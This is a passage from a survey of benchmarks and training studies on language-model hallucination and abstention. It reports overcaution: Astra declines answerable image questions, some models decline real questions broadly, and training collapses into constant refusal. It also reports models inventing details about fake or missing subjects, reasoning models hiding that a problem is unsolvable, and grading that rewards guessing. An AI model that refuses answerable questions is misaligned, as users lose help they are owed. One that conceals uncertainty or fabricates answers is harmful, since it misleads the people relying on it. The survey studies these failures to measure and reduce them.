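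Google's models moved much further in the other direction. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives hallucination rates of 22% to 94% for 26 models on the first version of the test, with Gemini 3 Flash at 92%. The 4% for the two Gemini 4 models comes from the newer set of questions, and those models are not direct replacements for Flash. Still, the change in questions is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Removing questions that models already answer correctly greatly lowers accuracy but has little direct effect on a rate calculated from the remaining questions.

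A model can have a lower hallucination rate than another without knowing more or being better at recognizing when it is unsure, although the lower rate implies one or the other according to the Stanford report. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, even if it knew nothing and could not tell easy questions from hard ones. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, had the third-lowest rate in version 1.1, at 8%.

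A model's size seems to affect its knowledge more reliably than how often it guesses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (November 2025) reported that larger models tended to be more accurate. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than some larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. All but three of the models tested at launch gave more wrong answers than right ones.

A net score combines the two properties by adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. A lawyer checking a citation might want a much higher threshold, and someone trying to identify a half-remembered film might accept a lower one. Artificial Analysis' choice is reasonable for a general ranking, but a different penalty could change the order of the models. If each wrong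 answer lost three points, for example, Fable 5.2 would score 43 and the invented cautious model 55.

### Asking about things that do not exist

Every question on AA-Omniscience has an answer. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) instead ask about 62,411 terms and named entities that they believe do not exist. They count a reply as a hallucination if it gives information about the subject as though it were real. This simplifies grading because no one has to check whether the details are correct.

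A program creates the names from pieces of real ones. For a term, it may replace "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to get "entermolecule chemistry". For an entity, it combines a common pattern with a more specific phrase, as in the imaginary conference "Methods in Intelligent Human". It then searches 3.4 billion documents and discards any name that appears in them. This removed 28% of the candidates.

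Six small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered questions about the full set. On average, they hallucinated in 16.2% of replies when asked directly whether a subject existed and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Over all question types, the rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular model.

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, most of them on smaller subsets. The table gives hallucination rates for some of these models on a subset of 1,060 invented terms.

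| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% |

Jung and Gonen suggest that models make up more when a question presumes its subject exists. This fits the large difference between the first two columns but can't be the whole explanation. A question about when a term originated also presumes that the term exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated less on that question than when asked directly whether the term exists.

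They also suggest that a question about meaning allows a wider range of plausible answers. A model can often construct a meaning from the parts of a term, but those parts give little indication of a date. Similarly, Dimitrova's name is a clue to her country but not to her birthday. All 17 models with published rates for invented entities made up places more often than dates, which is consistent with guessing from names. A name such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" suggests a city, but not when the festival began. The study did not test this explanation directly.

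Larger models did not always hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination mostly fell with size up to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B also hallucinated more than Llama 3.1 8B on most questions, but the two come from different releases, so size may not be the cause. Two models that write out their reasoning hallucinated at high rates on every question except the one about existence. Jung and Gonen note that this result agrees with AbstentionBench, a broader test of unanswerable questions.

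A reply can count as an abstention and still contain a falsehood. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened, Mistral 7B replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described a 2017 collision at Los Angeles airport that never took place. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false information in 17% of them, so the published rates miss some hallucinations.

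The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.6 Flash. The study does not include Gemini 4 or any version of Claude, so it can't show whether Gemini 4's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience extends to invented subjects.

### Do invented subjects stand in for rare ones?

Testing models on rare subjects is hard to do at scale because someone must find the correct answers. Jung and Gonen argue that invented subjects can stand in for rare ones. To test this, they asked eight models about both invented and real subjects. The rare real subjects appeared at most 15 times in the 3.4 billion documents, and the common ones at least 500 times.

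The researchers calculated abstention rates for 64 settings, each a combination of model, question type and kind of subject (terms or entities). Across these settings, abstention rates on invented subjects correlated more strongly with rates on rare subjects (0.777) than with rates on common ones (0.306). Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare subjects, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had misspelled a name. On common subjects, they were more likely to treat the subject as real but decline to give the detail.

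This is good evidence that a model that often declines questions about invented subjects will also often decline questions about rare ones. It doesn't show that the two rates are equal, because they can rise and fall together while one stays much higher. The 64 settings also come from only eight models, so they are not 64 independent tests.

The proxy doesn't measure how often models are wrong about rare subjects, either. Any description of entermolecule chemistry as a real field is false, but an answer about a rare disease may be correct. If two models answered the same number of questions about rare diseases, one mostly correctly and the other mostly incorrectly, the proxy would not distinguish between them.

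The invented names also have flaws. Two people rated the invented entities as less specific than real rare ones, averaging 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.6. Some of the names may also refer to real things that the document search missed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using Google's search tool, identified 4.6% of a sample as real, but removing those names changed each hallucination rate by at most about one percentage point.

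Abstaining is always correct for an invented subject but may be excessive for a rare real one. The three models that abstained most on invented subjects (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more than others on common subjects. Jung and Gonen conclude that these models' good results may partly reflect a general tendency to decline.

Some of these refusals are correct. The researchers asked the same types of question about every subject, including where it "took place", and some common concepts have no particular date or place of origin. The abstention rate on common subjects therefore overstates how often models wrongly decline to answer, but it is still a useful check. A developer could reduce hallucination on invented names by making a model decline more questions of every kind, and only questions about real subjects would show that it was also declining questions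 it should answer.

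## Tests with incomplete documents and unanswerable questions

The information needed to answer a question can also be missing from the prompt. A company might give its chatbot help pages that cover only half of what customers ask, or a user might ask for the total cost of an order without giving any prices. Researchers who test such cases differ in what they tell the model to do. A test without instructions measures the model's default behavior, while one with clear instructions to abstain when information is missing comes closer to measuring whether the model can detect the gap.

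### Material that covers part of a question

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote five three-part questions about UK immigration, studying abroad and software. Each question came with six versions of short reference material, each covering one, two or all three parts. This gave 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each case five times. Haiku 4.5 also graded each part of the answers separately, counting any claim that the material did not support, even if the claim was true.

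In one question, a user asks whether they have to pay the health surcharge on UK visas, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered too. One version of the material states that visa holders pay the surcharge and that their dependants have the same entitlement to the National Health Service as they do. It contains nothing about what the payment buys. Equal entitlement doesn't establish that healthcare is free, though a reader could easily conclude that it is free for the whole family. A correct reply answers the parts about the surcharge and the family and leaves open whether care is free.

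Mohammadi's first prompt only introduced the text as reference material. Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the text did not cover, and Llama on 90%. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to point out anything it did not cover. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku 4.5 and 6% for Llama, though Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the covered parts. Both models could therefore avoid most unsupported claims when instructed to, and whether their default behavior is a fault depends on what the user wants.

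Most of the remaining errors overstated what the material contained. One text stated that many job sites prohibit bots, but a model asked about using one answered with an unqualified "No", as if all sites did. In another text, most programmes required an English score of 6.5, but the answer gave 6.5 as the score needed. A student with a lower score might then not apply to a programme that would have accepted that score.

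How common these overstatements are depends on the judge. Mohammadi had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, grade the same answers again.

| Model and prompt | Claims on uncovered parts, Haiku judge | Claims on uncovered parts, Sonnet judge | Additions to covered parts, Haiku judge | Additions to covered parts, Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, default | 71% | 85% | 25% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 90% | 93% | 26% | 41% |
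| Haiku 4.5, with instruction | 0% | 2% | 2% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction | 6% | 9% | 8% | 19% |

The instruction has a large effect under both judges, but the ranking of the models depends on the judge. With the default prompt, the Haiku judge marked 54% of all parts as handled correctly for Haiku 4.5 and 44% for Llama. The Sonnet judge marked 30% and 32%, which is no real difference. Haiku may be lenient toward its own answers, or it may miss subtle additions in any model's answers. People also find such additions hard to grade. When Mohammadi labeled 30 parts by hand without seeing the verdicts, the labels matched Haiku's on 20 and Sonnet's on 22.

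This is a small pilot. One person wrote the cases, grading rules and hand labels, and the 30 cases come from only five questions. The results are enough to show that an instruction can greatly change these two models' behavior, but not to estimate how often chatbots in general fill such gaps.

### Texts that leave out facts about a famous person

Social scientists use language models to label large collections of text, for example by recording the occupation each text gives for a person. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested whether models base these labels on the text or on what they remember about the person. They put the names of 995 people with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages into short descriptions of ordinary people. Some descriptions contradicted the facts about the famous person, and others left those facts out. Wang and Song instructed the models to use only what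 the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer that they could not determine the label.

One text was "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". It gives no occupation, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna labeled her an entertainer. In texts like this, Luna supplied the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time, their age bracket 14.9% of the time and their country 6.8% of the time. It never did so when an invented name replaced the famous one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never filled in these three facts from memory. None of the three models used remembered facts that the text contradicted.

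Of the 359 labels that Luna supplied without support in the text, 354 were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would find almost no errors. Luna made these errors by recalling facts about the person rather than by extrapolating. The models did extrapolate gender, however. When the name was the only indication of gender in a text, Luna assigned a gender about 32% of the time, Claude 14% and Gemini 7%.

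Wang and Song also showed the models names on their own, told them not to guess, and asked whether they recognized a specific real person. Claude claimed to recognize 5% of the invented names, Luna 15% and Gemini 20%. Some of these names may belong to real people, because the researchers removed only the names of fairly prominent people. False recognition did not lead to invented labels in the main test, perhaps because the models had no stored facts to supply.

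Luna's rate depended on the wording of the instructions. A warning that annotators with low accuracy would be removed raised the difference in occupation labels between famous and invented names from 17.0 to 25.7 points. A promised bonus for every specific label raised it to 29.3. A reminder that the person might only share a name with somebody famous reduced it to zero. The original instructions had already ruled out outside knowledge, but Luna followed this rule reliably only when the prompt mentioned the particular mistake. The reminder also reduced Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7% in texts that did indicate gender through pronouns. Replacing the names with a placeholder removed the problem without reducing this accuracy.

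### An invented price in the question

Questions can contain invented facts too. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added made-up premises to school arithmetic problems. One problem implies that Jones has 14 items but gives no price. When Madiraju added the premise that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the added premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42.

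The problem supports neither premise, but only the one about the price can be used in a calculation. Madiraju tested four open models on 150 problems, comparing unsupported premises that can be used in a calculation with ones that can't. A reply can object to the premise and still give an answer, so the rates in the table can add up to more than 100%.

| Model | Objects, useless premise | Objects, usable premise | Answers, useless premise | Answers, usable premise |
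|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

With premises about people who did not appear in the problem, the models also objected less often when they could use the premise.

Accepting the price in the question may be reasonable. Nobody told the models to reject the question's premises, and people often ask what a total would be at a given price. Madiraju acknowledges this and claims only that models check for missing support much less once they have something to calculate with. That drop in checking would matter more if the price came from a search result or another program instead of the user. In a related test with encyclopedia passages, some replies also attributed the invented figure to the passage, which goes beyond accepting a premise.

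Another of Madiraju's experiments is harder to explain as cooperation. Gemma 4 E2B received partly worked solutions with an intermediate number either missing or wrong. In both cases, it could check the solution against the problem. When the change came midway through the solution, the model reached the right answer 77.5% of the time if the number was missing but only 22.5% of the time if it was wrong. This result comes from one small model, and none of the four models in the study has more than 26 billion parameters.

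### Six kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They also included answerable questions, to catch models that abstain too much. One of their examples is a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog, when the vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram and the user hasn't given the dog's weight. They group the questions into six kinds, which overlap somewhat:

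- **Answer unknown:** nobody has an agreed answer.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on a person's views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** the supplied text or problem lacks a necessary detail.
- **Underspecified intent:** the user's meaning is unclear.

Abstention here also includes asking for clarification or adding caveats. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a medical set with missing patient information. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

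The researchers then compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were trained from. Recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It was lower even on mathematics, where reasoning training had improved accuracy on answerable problems. The researchers had made math problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, and the reasoning models often made up the missing details. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but lowered abstention or left it about the same.

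Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards are responsible, because they favor definite answers. Checkpoints from another model, Tülu 3, support this, since abstention generally improved in the earlier stages of post-training and then declined in the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The evidence on reasoning is still narrow, with two main comparisons and models from 2024 and early 2025. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model graded the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

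The models' chains of reasoning often mentioned uncertainty that was absent from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but don't tell the user when it isn't. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision, so the low abstention on these questions is partly due to the models' default behavior.

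### When an instruction is not enough

Several tests from 2026 gave models an explicit way to abstain, and the results varied widely. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. Eight models answered each question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5.05 percentage points on average.

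The table shows four of the models. The shares of right and wrong answers in it are approximate, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, answer present | Wrong, answer present | Abstains, answer present | Abstains, answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
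| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2% |

A small change is not surprising in a model that often can't identify the right option, because it has little reason to notice that the option is gone. Astra's result is more telling. When the right answer was present, Astra was nearly always correct if it chose to answer. After the answer was removed, it still chose an option 26% of the time, and every option was wrong. It therefore probably picked wrong answers to many questions that it would otherwise have got right. (Models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible.)

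Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is present. Their figures for over-abstention are probably too high, since a model that doesn't know the answer is right to abstain.

How often a model answers unanswerable questions also depends on the questions and their format. When Wilcox and colleagues removed the right option from each question, Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose one of the others about 90% of the time. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), the same model answered 17% to 54% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the benchmark. Several Qwen models answered 90% to 100% of them.

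Some missing information is hard to notice without solving most of the problem. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad in *Load-Bearing Context*. In these puzzles, a solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains *hoti*, the word for "is", and two questions depend on it. The researchers made two versions of every puzzle, deleting a random example from one and the most important example from the other. They told the models to write "N/A" for anything the remaining examples could not settle.

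GPT-5.4 abstained on 2 of the 106 altered puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash on 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30. Excluding puzzles on which the model had also abstained before the deletion, the counts fall to 0, 2 and 21. Claude's 21 split almost evenly between the random and the targeted deletions, so its abstentions had little to do with how much damage the deletion did.

Not all of these failures to abstain were mistakes. The researchers treated a question as unsolvable if it required a whole word that no remaining example contained, but a solver can sometimes construct the word from related forms. The puzzles are also public, so a model may remember the answers. Either could explain why Gemini's score often stayed the same after a deletion.

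Models do better when information is obviously missing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview avoided hallucination on 93.8% of prompts that referred to a missing attachment or left a placeholder blank. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, ten models each abstained in at least 30 of 36 runs on questions with insufficient evidence, but Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only five.

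Some of the cautious models in *EarthRecord* also declined questions that the images could answer. GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39% of runs on answerable questions about recognizing what an image showed. In most of those runs it didn't open an image, so the abstentions could not have been based on whether the evidence was sufficient. Astra declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time.

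Newer models are also better at rejecting nonsensical questions. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models of every brand accepted such questions at least half the time until mid-2025, and later that year Claude models began to reject more than 70% of them. Arena, reporting on a test of over 80 models, attributes the difference to training choices rather than to size or reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that further training improved reasoning models' results on AbstentionBench.

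### Questions nobody can answer and questions the model can't

A model that abstains may still be wrong about the reason. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, distinguish *data uncertainty*, where a question has no single answer or lacks necessary information, from *model uncertainty*, where an answer exists but the model can't produce it. A model facing data uncertainty should ask the user for more detail or explain that nobody knows, whereas one facing model uncertainty could search or use a calculator.

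One test question asks which joke an editor removed from Wikipedia's dragon article on a leap day before 2008. The edit history contains the answer, but models without access to it often called the question vague. They made the opposite mistake on a problem about two chocolate makers that gives one person's output only as a fraction of the other's. The problem doesn't give enough information to calculate the total in pounds, but models often blamed their own inability to find the missing values.

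The test has more than 3,500 questions. The answerable ones are hard without outside help, and many require several facts or olympiad mathematics. The model must give an answer or one of two labels, "Data Uncertain" and "Model Uncertain". Each label's score is an F1, which combines recall R (the share of relevant cases that receive the label) with precision P (the share of its uses that are correct, after adjusting for the sizes of the two groups):

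F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for some of the 18 models.

| Model | Facts: data uncertain | Facts: model uncertain | Math: data uncertain | Math: model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
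| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

On factual questions, all 18 models were better at identifying flawed questions than at identifying their own limits. A model that guesses a birthday for Mila Dimitrova has failed to identify its own limits. The pattern did not hold for mathematics questions, where several models were better at identifying their own limits.

The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solved slightly more of the answerable math problems than the ordinary version (80.0% against 78.9%), but it never correctly used the "Model Uncertain" label on those it failed. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on solvable problems leads models to treat a question as flawed when they can't solve it. In Qwen3-32B, turning on reasoning lowered the model's recognition of its own limits in mathematics but improved it on factual questions, from 55.2 to 65.0.

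These scores don't directly penalize a model for declining questions it could have answered. Each of those questions counts as one the model failed, and "Model Uncertain" counts as the right label. GPT-5 mini answered only 2.4% of the factual questions correctly, but it may have been able to answer some of the ones it declined. When the researchers required models to answer every question, accuracy on the factual questions was higher.

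The prompt explained both labels, so the models probably did not score low because they misunderstood the task. Ren and colleagues also compared their prompt with one that allowed only a general "I don't know". In the two models for which they break down the replies, asking for a reason left the overall abstention rate about the same, and the reasons the models gave were often wrong.

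## Fine-tuning and scoring experiments: guessing or abstaining

Whether a model guesses or abstains depends partly on what its developers reward after pretraining. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train it on example questions with target answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### The answer a model falls back on

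Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed an explanation for what a fine-tuned model does when it lacks the answer. If the pretrained model has already stored something useful about a training question, it can learn to connect the question with its answer. Otherwise, this is much harder, but the model can still lower its average loss by giving the one response that works best across all such unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues called this response a "blind guess" and predicted that models would fall back on it when users ask about other unfamiliar subjects.

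They tested this on Llama 2 7B. To measure how unfamiliar each trivia question was, they had the pretrained model answer it 12 times and counted the wrong answers. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the TriviaQA question set:

- **Correct answers throughout:** every question came with its correct answer.
- **"I don't know" for unfamiliar questions:** only familiar questions kept their correct answers.
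- **"I don't know" regardless of familiarity:** the total share of these labels was the same, but they were not tied to what the model knew.

The model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The model trained with "I don't know" labels on unfamiliar questions increasingly gave that reply instead. When the labels were unrelated to familiarity, the model's abstentions were too. Examples of "I don't know" therefore have to be attached to the questions the model can't answer, not just added to the training data.

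The answers a model falls back on for unfamiliar questions can be arbitrary. In a multiple-choice experiment where the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved toward an even split between the two.

Kang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning with two scoring schemes. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but one gave −3 for abstaining and the other gave 0. On a question with four choices, a model with no information earns on average

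0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

The average score for a random guess is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the model trained under the first scheme guessed at random more often, and the model trained under the second abstained more often. An answer with probability p of being right earns 5p − 3 points on average, so abstaining for 0 points is better whenever p is below 60%, while abstaining for −3 is never better than guessing.

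The same problem can also affect the scores. For long texts, developers often train a separate *reward model* to do the scoring. Kang and colleagues' reward model rated unfamiliar falsehoods as true when all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were true. They found that such overestimates did more harm than underestimates when they used reward models to train for factual accuracy.

These experiments used one small, old model and test questions similar to the training questions. They show that developers can choose what a model falls back on when it doesn't know the answer to one type of question, but they don't show that the model will do the same for other types.

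### Fine-tuning on new facts

On this account, fine-tuning on correct answers could increase hallucination. If the model can't connect an answer to anything it has stored, the example mainly teaches it to give specific answers without a basis. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues as showing that fine-tuning on new information can lower hallucination rates at first but raise them later.

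In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used ordinary fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers to questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions. They then tested it on CRAG and three other question sets without giving it documents to consult. Wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, right answers fell from 32.1% to 24.8%, and the model stopped abstaining. For Qwen2.5 7B, wrong answers rose from 61.4% to 78.7% and right answers fell slightly. The training questions covered both facts the models knew and facts they didn't, so these results don't isolate the effect of new facts.

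### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

Developers also choose between models and training methods by their test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average. Even a guess at Mila Dimitrova's birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point. Since some answer always has a probability above zero, Kalai and colleagues conclude that abstaining is never optimal under such grading.

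"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks that were prominent on leaderboards in mid-2025, covering areas such as science, mathematics and software. Nine of them marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a reply containing a falsehood.

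The argument about scores is a proof, and the survey is easy to check. It is harder to establish that these scores are a major reason hallucination persists, because developers rarely publish how they choose between versions of a model. The *Nature* version of the paper shows that the less reliable of two models can score higher on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring, and then telling them that only right answers would earn credit.

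| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini was more accurate but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. With it, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

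The table also gives a rough measure of how much GPT-5-mini over-abstains. When told to guess, it answered an additional 62% of the questions, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right, so most of its abstentions were reasonable unless the penalty for a wrong answer is close to zero.

### Stating the cost of an error

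The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To set this threshold at t, the penalty must be

L = t/(1 − t)

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Average score for "Bulgaria" at p = 0.9 |
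|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 |

The September 2025 text mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%. The *Nature* version gives the correct value of 3.

Some school examinations have long subtracted points for wrong answers. The new proposal is to state the penalty in each question, and to do so in the main benchmarks as well as in special tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues call a question that states its penalty *open rubric*. When the penalty is not stated, a model that usually guesses scores better if the penalty is low, and one that often abstains scores better if it is high. Stating the penalty lets a single model do well at every level by adjusting how often it abstains.

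Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safety measure on four models to see how grading affects its appeal. Each model answers every SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. The table compares results before and after adding this check. As in *AA-Omniscience*, the net score is right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not mentioned | Net score, penalty not mentioned | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
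|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

A developer would reject the check based on accuracy alone but adopt it based on the net score. This reversal occurs whether or not the prompt mentions the penalty, so the penalty itself accounts for it. Mentioning the penalty also raised the net scores of all four models even without the check, most of all for Grok 4.

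But the models did not adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A stated threshold is useful only if the model can identify which of its answers meet it.

Adoption has been partial. Kalai and colleagues cite the net score in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and *AA-Omniscience* has used the same scoring since November 2025. Both use a single penalty of 1, whereas Kalai and colleagues recommend a range of penalties. They acknowledge the objection that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to normal use. Grading every reply as right, wrong or an abstention also ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess Bulgaria".

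### Training with a separate score for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also used such penalties in training, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In a group of one abstention and one wrong answer, the abstention therefore becomes more likely. In their right-or-wrong baseline, both would score −1, so neither would become more likely. In a group of one abstention and one right answer, the three-score system makes the right answer more likely.

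The table gives the average results for Llama 3.1 8B on the four question sets, without documents. For the version that used "I don't know" labels, Wei and colleagues applied the label to any training question that the model got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
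| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three scores | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Using three scores instead of right-or-wrong scoring cut wrong answers by 42.8 percentage points and right answers by 5.7 points. Qwen2.5 7B lost a larger share of its right answers, more than a third, as they fell from 28.6% to 18.6% while wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%. Fine-tuning Qwen with "I don't know" labels left slightly fewer wrong answers (11.3%) but only about half as many right ones (9.8%).

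Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. The next table gives results for Llama on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents. Answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above the break-even probability.

| Score for abstaining | Break-even probability | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
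| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a score of 0 is best because it gives the highest net score. If the penalty for each wrong answer were three points instead of one, the three versions would score −23.0, −1.6 and 3.1, with the most cautious version scoring highest.

*TIAR* (2026) criticizes the 50% break-even point as a fixed threshold that ignores question difficulty. It proposes a score for abstaining that runs from 1 when all the model's attempts at a question fail to −1 when they all succeed. If p is the success rate, abstaining scores 1 − 2p and attempting an answer scores 2p − 1 on average. The two are still equal at p = 0.5, so the new score doubles the difference between answering and abstaining without moving the threshold.

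*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 point for an abstention or a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could maximize this score by abstaining every time. But according to the paper, the easiest way to raise the score with little change in behavior is to keep the confident right answers and abstain on the rest. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and 27.5% in GPQA, a difficult science test. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% of its previous value.

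### When training ends in constant refusal

Scores that reward abstention can also produce a model that abstains on everything. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can happen under GRPO with scores of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, the groups that most affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the method keeps favoring abstention. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the group gives no training signal, so the model may keep abstaining even on questions it could have learned to answer.

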